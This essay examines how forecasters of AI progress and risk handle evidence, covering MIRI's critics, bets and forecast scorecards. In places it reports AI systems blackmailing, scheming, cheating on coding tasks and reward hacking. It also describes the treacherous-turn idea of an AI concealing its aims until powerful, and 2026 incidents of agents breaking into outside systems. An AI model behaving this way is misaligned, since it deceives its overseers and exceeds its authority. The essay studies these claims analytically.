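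MIRI's later publications also mention both parts of the problem. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI wrote that a system smart enough to work out what people intend must also be built to pursue it, a distinction its staff drew again in 2023. The agenda also called it implausible that anyone could write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about.

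Lauro Langosco, defending MIRI, argues that people could always have tried to specify human values by pointing at a person, and that part of the difficulty is defining what the pointer refers to. He concludes that being able to point at a language model instead, with slightly worse results, doesn't make specification easier. This underrates the practical difference, because a programmer can copy a language model and have it rate millions of outcomes, which nobody can do with a person. But asking that many questions also creates a problem that ordinary use of GPT-4 doesn't reveal. Suppose a judge rates 999 outcomes in 1,000 correctly. If you show it ten everyday plans, there is a 99% chance that you won't see a mistake. A system that searches a million plans for the highest rating will come across about a thousand mistakes, and if the judge has badly overrated even one plan, the system may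 choose it.

Barnett expected this kind of reply. He thinks demanding much better than human judgment is unreasonable and inconsistent with the essay about wishes, where Yudkowsky says the judgments that need capturing are in an ordinary person's brain. Barnett is right about the essay. But he also notes that people on LessWrong, the forum where most of this argument took place, discussed such extreme cases extensively in the forum's early years, so MIRI's defenders did not invent the difficulty after GPT-4.

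How much MIRI should concede depends on how much of the problem it thought specification was. In an invented example, a pessimist in 2017 thinks a good outcome requires both solving specification and getting the AI to care, and gives the first a 50% chance and the second 10%. The chance of a good outcome is then 5%. If GPT-4 raises the chance for specification to 90%, the chance of a good outcome nearly doubles, to 9%, but the pessimist still expects disaster. A pessimist who had given specification 90% from the start would have little to concede. Soares says he has long thought "the lion's share" of the problem was pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, but the older passages Barnett quotes don't include a probability.

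Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, acknowledged that the two of them hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and said that this had changed some of their models. MIRI was less candid about specification. The older texts do say that a machine has to care, so MIRI isn't setting a new standard by saying that caring was always the hard part. But its reply leaves out a difficulty that the same texts describe at length, so MIRI avoids the question of what progress on that difficulty is worth.

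Barnett later admitted that his careless wording had made his post easy to misread. A reviewer of the post on LessWrong thought that the community's views had changed between about 2007 and 2023, and that many people hadn't noticed changing their minds. This explanation is more charitable than evasion, and it fits what Fischhoff and Beyth found about how people remember their own forecasts.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

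Two years later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a much broader charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which had come out that September. The three founded Mechanize, which sells training environments for AI agents and aims to automate all work. If the book is right, their company is helping to bring about a catastrophe, so they have an obvious reason to want the book to be wrong. But Barnett was arguing with MIRI before the company existed, so his business can't fully explain his views.

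They summarize the book as arguing that AI systems developed with anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

The critics' main complaint is a lack of evidence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But the thesis is about what current training methods produce, so they expect it to predict something about the systems those methods have already produced. They say the chapter making the central argument relies on a dialogue between aliens and a story about an invented company, and cites essentially no research.

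The closest thing to evidence they found is a list in the book's online appendix. It includes a Claude model that blackmailed people and schemed, models that chose to let a person die in a scenario Anthropic invented, another Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". It also includes a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users excessively, and chatbots that drove people to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look like what a theory of alien drives predicts, not what you'd expect if making AIs nice were easy.

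Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognizably human behavior, since Hitler was a person and people also cheat and flatter. They add that such behavior is rare. Their first point is a fair objection to the word "alien", because a model could have picked up any of these habits from human writing. But the resemblance to humans is less reassuring than they suggest. As a reader replied to them on the Effective Altruism Forum, a single person who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, since that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Anyone who thinks developers can reliably make AI nice still has to explain these behaviors, whether or not they are alien.

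The next disagreement is over how strongly an AI's good behavior indicates good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a friendly chatbot is weak evidence of friendly motives, because its developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

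The comparison leaves out that we trust the coworker because we have met thousands of people and know that hardly any of them poison their colleagues. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent machines. But Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior as evidence for their theory, so by the symmetry test good behavior must count at least a little against it. Their position is consistent if training makes friendly talk likely whatever the model's motives are, because friendliness is then weak evidence and misbehavior that survives the training is stronger evidence. They do say "not very much evidence" rather than none, so friendly behavior should lower their confidence slightly, and the effect could add up as people use AI in more varied situations.

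Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from evolution. Natural selection favored people who had children, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception, and no one could have predicted this from the selection process alone. They expect training to produce similar surprises. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like childhood learning than like evolution, since someone raised in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to share that view.

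This objection is serious because it explains why the analogy might fail. It shows that developers have finer control over a model than evolution had over us, but not that the model's behavior will stay the same in situations very different from its training, where the book expects trouble. Their own example illustrates this. Medieval Christians learned that lending at interest was a sin. When trade made lending profitable, the rule survived, but not as its teachers had intended, with merchants devising contracts that paid interest under other names.

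The last step in the book's argument is that engineers will get only one try. Before some point an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and after it the AI would succeed if it tried, so every safeguard has to work the first time it matters. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off and much too weak to take over the world. They argue that AIs will also spend time in between, where people can see what goes wrong and fix it, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

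A long middle period only helps if the problems that appear in it resemble the ones that come later. Another reply on the forum argues that they may not, because some dangerous behavior, such as a system deceiving its trainers, may require abilities that weaker systems lack, or may be easy to correct in them. The commenter also complains that when researchers provoke such behavior in an experiment, critics dismiss it as artificial, even though the experiment was only meant to show that the behavior is possible. Critics who demand evidence from today's systems but dismiss every demonstration make their view hard to refute.

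Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the general charge that they predict nothing along the way by arguing that the end of a process can be predictable when its course is not. If you drop an ice cube into hot water, you can't predict where each molecule will go, but you can predict that the ice will melt. This is true, and it means that someone who can't forecast next year's AI may still be able to forecast something about AI.

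People are sure that an ice cube will melt in hot water because they have seen a lot of ice melt, and because the theory of heat also makes many smaller predictions, such as that the cube will melt faster in hotter water. Nobody has watched a superintelligence, so confidence in the endpoint has to come from a theory that has been right about something else. Barnett and his colleagues are asking for evidence of that kind, and the ice cube analogy doesn't provide it.

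Evidence can also favor one theory over another only if they predict different things. Pessimists have long expected AI to become general and to act on its own, and they have been right against people who thought neither would happen soon. That isn't evidence against Barnett, who expects the same thing but thinks it will turn out well. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence against the pessimists, who expect it later.

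### What would change their minds

Both sides have said something about what evidence would matter to them. Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that the book's theory would most naturally predict such plots. So they must accept that catching an AI in such a plot, outside a contrived test, would support the theory, though they don't say how often it would have to happen. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people can, but losing would have changed only his view of specification.

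The passages that Barnett and colleagues quote from Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify a rate of misbehavior, a level of ability or a date at which the absence of misbehavior would count against the pair's theory. The most useful thing either side could add is a comparison between models. If a newer, more capable model misbehaves less than its predecessor in situations it wasn't trained on, that would fit the view that training produces the values developers want. If it misbehaves less only in situations its developers have patched, and as much as before in new ones, the pessimists' account looks better.

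### GPT-5 and the claim that it was never about timing

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Opponents of the risk pessimists took this as evidence against them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

The journalist Garrison Lovely then wrote an article for MIT Technology Review based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Its opening also appears in his newsletter, Obsolete, as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. He found that they still believed AGI was possible and extremely dangerous, and saw the disappointment over GPT-5 as a distraction that revealed little. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case "isn't about imminence".

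Russell's remark has a good deal of support in the older literature, even if it sounds like a convenient clarification after a setback. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* both argue that powerful AI would be dangerous whenever it came. For people who hold that view, a model weaker than they expected is evidence that powerful AI will come later, but not that it will be less dangerous.

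This pattern doesn't hold for everyone Lovely interviewed. Daniel Kokotajlo's warnings had relied heavily on short timelines. Most interviewees said their own timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, a concession the evidence called for. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the longer-term change in expert forecasts mattered more. Experts used to expect AGI in many decades, and most now expect it in anywhere from a few years to twenty. She said even thirty years would be soon enough to justify a lot of work.

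Learning that the world had more time to prepare should also have made them slightly less pessimistic about the outcome, unless they thought nobody would use that time. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time," which makes sense only if the extra time makes a catastrophe less likely. When Kokotajlo complained that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, he came close to saying that nobody would use the time.

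Lovely interviewed people who still work on AI safety, so he would have been less likely to speak to anyone whom GPT-5 had persuaded to stop worrying.

Sacks and Krishnan did worse by the same standard. The release had bugs, and OpenAI angered users by briefly removing its older models, but neither is evidence about how close AGI is. The model set records on benchmarks, though many users liked it less. No forecast's date for AGI had passed yet. Calling the pessimists' forecasts "proven wrong" because of one poor launch was the same mistake a pessimist makes by calling one accident proof of doom. About a year later, timelines to self-improving AI were shortening again.

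### False alarms when the danger is growing

People had raised alarms about earlier systems as well, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-2, and no disaster followed. In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander argues that such false alarms don't refute warnings about later systems. He imagines a patient who insists on taking larger and larger doses of an untested drug. His doctor warns him against each dose, and each time nothing happens. The patient still can't infer that larger doses are safe, because if there is a lethal dose, a careful doctor will have been wrong about every dose before it.

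The obvious objection is that if a doctor keeps warning that the next dose may be lethal, no number of survived doses can prove the doctor wrong. The same reasoning could be used to warn against drinking water.

Some arithmetic shows how far each of them is right. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that one of ten increasing doses is fatal and that, if so, each is equally likely to be the fatal one. Each dose the patient survives should change two of your probabilities.

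| Doses survived | Chance that a fatal dose remains among the ten | Chance that the next dose is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |
| 9 | 9% | 9% |

The patient should become less worried about the drug overall, while the doctor should become more worried about the next dose. Alexander is therefore right that the earlier false alarms don't make the next step safe. The critics are right that the false alarms count against the warnings, because by the ninth dose the doctor should think the drug is probably harmless within this range.

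All of this depends on there being ten doses. If the doctor never says how large a dose he has in mind, he can add an eleventh and a twelfth after the first ten prove harmless, and keep his confidence at 50% indefinitely. Pessimists who use this argument should therefore say which levels of ability they think are dangerous, and how likely the danger is to begin at each. "More capable than today" isn't enough, since that will be true of every future system.

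Marcus worries about a different problem, that the loudest warnings about generative AI may leave us with a boy who cried wolf when true AGI arrives. In the fable, the villagers are right to stop relying on the boy's cries but wrong to conclude that there is no wolf. Similarly, earlier false alarms may be weak evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous but strong evidence about whether a particular person's warnings are worth listening to.

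Some theories go further than Alexander and predict that AI will behave well until it is powerful. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. An AI that wants something its makers wouldn't allow would do best to cooperate until it is strong enough to get it, so its good behavior would look the same as that of an AI with good motives. Bostrom published this in 2014, well before there were well-behaved chatbots, so pessimists didn't invent it to explain them away. But if AIs with good and bad motives would both behave well, good behavior can't show which motives an AI has, and pessimists who rely on the treacherous turn give up nearly all the evidence that ordinary use could provide. To make their claim testable, they need to predict something else that an outsider could look for, such as signs of concealment inside the model, or worse behavior when a model believes nobody is watching. They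 also can't cite bad behavior by weak systems as straightforward confirmation, since a competent schemer would have hidden it. A weak system that schemes badly does show that models can acquire such motives, and that people can sometimes catch them early.

### When AI agents broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI agents entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission. These intrusions were much closer to what pessimists had warned about than anything a chatbot had done, and they changed the public argument. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and rivals including Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

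Pessimists had predicted something like the break-ins. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any system pursuing a goal would tend to acquire resources and resist interference unless its designers prevented it. AI 2027, published a year before the break-ins, described a model that by early 2027 could hack into servers and install copies of itself. These predictions covered only the general kind of event, and AI 2027 described what the model could do, not what it would be inclined to do. Even so, a pessimist who cites them isn't reinterpreting anything after the fact.

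It is harder to say which theory the incidents support. On the strong theory, training gives AI systems preferences of their own, and they break rules to pursue them. On a milder one, training rewards a system for completing tasks and doesn't penalize it enough for using forbidden means, so it sometimes uses them. The milder theory requires no hidden aims and describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that its makers didn't intend. A few months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had listed it among the most plausible future risks.

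MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), an article in its Japanese edition, gives a milder explanation, attributing the break-ins to defective models whose training had gone wrong, not to models that were too clever. It asks whether the companies calling for a slowdown wanted to reduce risk or to contain their own embarrassment. A pessimist can accept this explanation without being reassured, because Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that training goes wrong without developers noticing. They further claim that the results get deadlier as the systems get stronger, which defective but limited models can't confirm.

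The incidents are strong evidence against the view that developers had their agents firmly under control. They do little to distinguish the strong theory from the milder one, because both predicted rule-breaking. The agents' behavior once they were inside is more useful for telling the two apart. An agent that takes only what it needs to finish its task, and stops when the task ends, fits the milder theory. One that keeps its access afterwards for no assigned purpose, or hides from its developers when this doesn't help with the task, fits the strong theory better.

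The incidents also bear on the argument about having only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the safe period as the time when an AI "can't escape onto the internet" and improve itself or invent new biotechnology. By 2026, agents could get into systems without authorization, and people could still find out and respond. Breaking into one organization's computers is far less than the escape the book describes, so this doesn't refute the book. But it is the middle ground that Barnett and colleagues predicted, in which AIs can evade control in some circumstances and not in others. They also predicted that people would use this period to correct what went wrong. That prediction holds only if break-ins become rarer as models improve, including kinds that developers haven't specifically trained against.

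People who forecast safe outcomes and counted quiet years as evidence for their view also have to count incidents as evidence against it. They can't switch to the standard that nobody has died unless they already held it.

The September alarm also involved much repetition of old claims. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* traces the alarm to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The article objects that such claims weren't new, and that journalists had asked few questions about where they came from because they assumed that the technology's makers know best. A claim's age doesn't count against it, and an old prediction that fits new evidence is in a better position than one made up afterward to fit it. But the sincerity of the people repeating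 the claim isn't new evidence, and the article is right that outsiders learn nothing from a resignation about how AI systems behave.

According to Prospect, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. This estimate is more precise than most warnings because it gives an event, a deadline and a lower bound on the probability, but it is still almost impossible to check by waiting. The chance of survival is 90% if the risk is 10% and 99% if the risk is 1%, so ten years of survival would lower the odds of the 10% figure relative to the 1% figure by only about 9%. A forecast of what AI agents will do in the meantime, such as how often they will break into systems or hide what they have done, would test his view much more rigorously, and people could check it before any catastrophe.

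## Bets, scorecards and tests agreed in advance

A forecaster is easier to hold to account if they agreed with an opponent, before the result, on what would count against them. People who made such agreements about AI have seldom tried to change the written terms afterwards. Instead, they have argued about what a word in the terms meant or how much the result should affect their other beliefs.

Yudkowsky has an agreement of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid first because a pessimist who wins can't collect afterwards. Doubling the money in thirteen years is a return of about 5.5% a year. If Caplan could have earned 3% elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $147, so he gains from the bet on average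 if the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 is below about 27%.

The bet has a date, which Yudkowsky's general argument lacks. But if he is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it. Losing would disprove only his claim about 2030, not his argument that powerful AI would be dangerous whenever it came.

### Caplan's exams

Caplan was also skeptical of AI's capabilities. In January 2023 he reported that ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labor economics midterm, and said this reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts cherry-pick the best output. Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, challenged him to a bet.

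*AI Bet!* (Caplan, 2023) describes a bet between Caplan and Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow it one attempt at each, and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair. Caplan accepted Tabarrok as referee even though Tabarrok disagreed with him and had already told him that existing AIs could beat most of their students.

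About three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 on the same midterm, where 60 earned an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even chance of an A or a B by 2029. He had relied on his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise, and he wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me."

Caplan first suspected that the exam, which he had posted online, had leaked into the training data. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he also checked by giving GPT-4 an exam from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed, and it got the highest score in the class. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) calls the result "Biblical" and compares himself to the apostle Thomas, who believed only after touching Jesus's wounds.

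Caplan did not concede the bet, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and because inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. This was fair, since the terms require five As on six exams and Barnett himself wrote that he wasn't sure GPT-4 could win him the bet. Caplan did the opposite of shifting the goalposts, because he changed his mind while his money was still at stake.

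The remaining weakness is the grading. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett describes giving GPT-4 the exam separately and scoring it at 66 points while trying to imitate Caplan's strictness. On a question about immigration, Caplan gave GPT-4's answer 15 points out of 20, and Barnett gave a very similar answer 9. Barnett was the harsher grader even though he stood to gain from a high mark, but a gap that large could decide an exam near the borderline.

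### Scott Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't reliably draw a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". He bet a commenter $100 that AI would master such compositions by June 2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts. A model had to get every element right for at least three of five prompts. One prompt asked for pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

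In September 2022 Alexander claimed victory with pictures from Google's Imagen, but an independent evaluation found that they didn't meet the terms. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney fell short in January 2024, and ChatGPT 4o succeeded around the deadline. The forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* describes the judge, Edwin Chen of the data company Surge, as a very strict grader who might object that the basketball wasn't red enough.

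Without written terms, an enthusiast like Alexander could have kept claiming that he had won a three-year bet in three months. He was right that the problem would go away, but it took over two years longer than he had predicted. He still won because the terms gave him far more time than he had said he needed, so a count of his wins alone would miss this error.

### The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu conceded

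In April 2022 a post on LessWrong gave a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and his later co-founder Tamay Besiroglu thought this greatly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen:

- an AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
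- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- an AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS;
- an AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a laboratory uses more than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion, to train one model;
- a robot washes and puts away dishes reliably at close to human speed;
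- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for the start of 2026 and three-to-one odds in their favor for the start of 2030. One person took the 2026 bet at $500 a side, and another staked $1,500 against their $500 on 2030. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but that it was worth making at those odds. You therefore need to know the odds to infer what a bettor expects from the side he took.

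Within months an AI did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only a formula and some arithmetic. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of the small model GPT-2. He concluded that the test was "surprisingly easy", not that language models were surprisingly good at math.

This is the familiar defence that the test was never the right one, but anyone could check it against the dataset, and Barnett still promised to pay if he lost. An opponent invited him to choose a test closer to what he had thought MATH measured and bet again at the same odds. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset and didn't want to spend time looking for one.

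Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the earlier deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the terms required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects, so it wasn't clear that even one of the seven events had happened. Barnett wrote that he would probably lose, and that a win on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. He later found poor reasoning behind almost every item except the dishwashing robot. By 2025 AI had met the benchmark and Olympiad conditions, but not the robot and Tesla conditions.

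The bet's outcome didn't settle the disagreement behind it. One reader argued that Barnett should now accept the original claim and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that his median date for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but that his date for AI that radically transforms human life was still 2047, down from about 2070. He didn't invent this distinction after losing, since he had said soon after offering the bet that he saw a huge gap between benchmarks and economic effects. But he had offered the bet to counter the claim that danger was near, so by the symmetry test he had to count a loss as some evidence for that claim, and he did so by moving his date 23 years earlier.

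Other readers objected to the terms of the offer. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI has no reason to accept a 50-50 bet, even if the seven events are somewhat more likely than that. The person who took the 2030 bet risked $1,500 to win $500, a return of 33% over almost eight years, and would collect the winnings in a world where money might matter less. So the shortage of takers was weak evidence of whether people with short timelines believed what they claimed.

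### Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks

The bet between Marcus and Brundage ends on 31 December 2027. Marcus wins unless a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if he wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet was worthwhile for Marcus if he had at least a 9% chance of winning, and for Brundage if he had at least a 91% chance.

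Three of the tasks call for a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery. The other seven include more checkable tasks, such as translating proofs into a form that software can verify, but AI could do all seven and still fall one short. Brundage therefore can't win unless the judges decide that AI has met at least one of those three standards.

In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader remarked that everyone agreed nobody had won the bet yet. A reply that appears to be from Marcus said his main claim since 2022 had been that training on more data would not by itself fix problems with hallucination and reasoning. The bet doesn't test that claim, because if a system with some new component did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the money but could reasonably keep the claim. In September 2026, with almost sixteen months to go, he wrote that, as far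 as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated Yudkowsky in late 2021 about how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely. They struggled to find a near-term event they disagreed about, and eventually chose whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%.

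Yudkowsky noticed that the existing challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest, and specified that he was forecasting only technical ability. This distinction mattered in July 2025, when Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores without having published their systems beforehand.

If the result had a probability of 0.16 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.08 on Christiano's, the likelihood ratio is 2. Since 0.16 is a minimum and 0.08 a maximum, the true ratio is at least 2. An outsider who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 0.67. If no AI had won gold by the end of 2025, the ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and the outsider would have moved only slightly towards Christiano, giving Yudkowsky's view a probability of 0.48.

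This is some evidence, but not much, because both men thought the event unlikely. A forecaster who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky's 16% by a ratio of about 3, more than Yudkowsky gained over Christiano. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem by 2025, and none did, but Yudkowsky had given no figure to compare it with. The result is also little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, because it bears on how fast AI improves, and both men were worried about the danger.

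### Forecasters who grade themselves

A forecaster can still write down predictions and return to them without an opponent. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He worded many of them as "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service in a major American city that would take passengers wherever they asked within a restricted area.

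Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in San Francisco by 2024 with nobody at the wheel, so Brooks's prediction looks eight years off. Brooks has argued in his reviews that such cars aren't truly driverless, because they call on remote staff when they get stuck. The objection is reasonable, since a service that needs many remote helpers has mostly moved its drivers elsewhere. But passengers are getting the service he described. He could make the objection testable by saying how rarely a car must ask for help to count as driverless. Without that threshold, he could reject even a car that asks once a year.

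AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI would outperform the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months later. In early 2026, its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the programming milestone would take about 35 months and arrive around March 2028. The 65% figure depends on the authors' judgment, since they chose how to combine the measures, but they published it even though it showed slower progress than they had predicted.

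Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, had more trouble with her ten forecasts for 2026, which paired an easier task with a harder one in each of five areas. By 13 August AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the Olympiad's hardest problem, and had probably made a simple visual novel. It hadn't made a coherent four-minute film, and nobody could say whether an agent could organize a child's birthday party. No AI had planned a wedding, and among the harder tasks only the mathematics paper was in doubt.

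It was unclear whether the agents could write up their own proofs, but Cotra leaned towards counting the paper because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. Readers can't verify what she had in mind in January, but she had given the task only a 20% chance, so counting the paper makes her forecast look worse. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the result, her forecast scores 0.64 if the task counts as done and 0.04 if it doesn't. Across ten forecasts, that ruling changes her average by 0.06.

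Cotra also had two AI models help with the scoring. One rated it likely that AI had already planned a birthday party, and at first it counted the short film as done. When she asked for the best examples of such films, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Accepting the first answer about the film would have meant recording faster progress than the evidence showed.

### Scoring other people's forecasts

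In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, scored their forecasts for the first five and a half years. It judged that 10 of the tasks had become possible, while the researchers had expected about 9. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.19, better than the 0.25 that someone would get by giving every task a 50% chance.

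A reader who was scoring the same survey then questioned some of the verdicts, and the scorer reversed two. One task was to beat the best human players at the video game StarCraft II at least half the time. An AI had beaten professionals, but it beat one of the very best only when he played under heavy restrictions. The verdict therefore depended on whom "the best human players" covers, and the scorer changed it to false. The other task was to explain concisely the moves of any game that a machine plays well. After ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble, the scorer changed that verdict to true. With both changes, the average rose to 0.21.

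The StarCraft reversal had no effect on the score, though it sounds like the bigger dispute. The researchers had given that task a 50% chance by then, which scores 0.25 either way. All of the change comes from the other task, which the scoring method had rounded down to 10%. The new verdict raised that task's score from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. Verdicts matter most for confident forecasts, so the criteria for those forecasts are the most worth writing carefully.

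The experts still did better than several simulated alternatives. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times as soon. A borderline ruling of this size would not reverse that comparison.

A more recent survey shows how the facts can shift even when the criteria hold. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025 for a project called AI Digest. Most had fast timelines, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI above 10%, so many were risk pessimists as well as enthusiasts about its speed. Epoch AI published the results for five benchmarks:

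| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did fairly well, and those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. But Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3%, and its correction after publication doubled the median forecaster's error on that test. The forecasters overestimated the result on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI found soon afterwards that some of its tests rejected correct answers.

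Another four questions each asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in one category. It raised three of the ratings, and the median forecasts had put the chances of those increases at 60%, 30% and 65%. These forecasts score an average of about 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. OpenAI had dropped the fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so that question has no answer. The median forecast for it was 40%, so the average across all four would have been 0.28 if it had resolved yes and 0.23 if it had resolved no. The question writers had fixed the criterion in advance, but applying it depended on OpenAI continuing to rate that category.

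### Terms that miss the belief

Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum bet $5,000 against $25,000 on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion. A commenter later wrote that both AI companies had already earned too much for a crash under this definition. According to another comment, a crash was still fairly likely because investment could slump while customers kept paying for subscriptions.

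Investment and revenue are different things, so that isn't evasion. But anyone who made such a comment ought to have objected to the terms when the bet began. Although the terms were clear, the three thresholds didn't capture what some people meant by a crash.

A skeptic can also set terms that are too strict for himself. In 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet that AI would not transform the economy by February 2029, and tried to word the bet so that nobody could move the goalposts. Kling points out in *AI and the Economy* that deBoer wins only if all of his conditions hold. One condition is that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. A tiny category could do that in an otherwise normal economy, so deBoer could lose the bet even if he was right that AI would not transform the economy.

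In a bet with Caplan, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms, which require the loser to concede in public within three months of a clear result. This prevents the loser from avoiding a public admission, but it doesn't specify how much he should change his mind.

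### Agreeing beforehand how far to move

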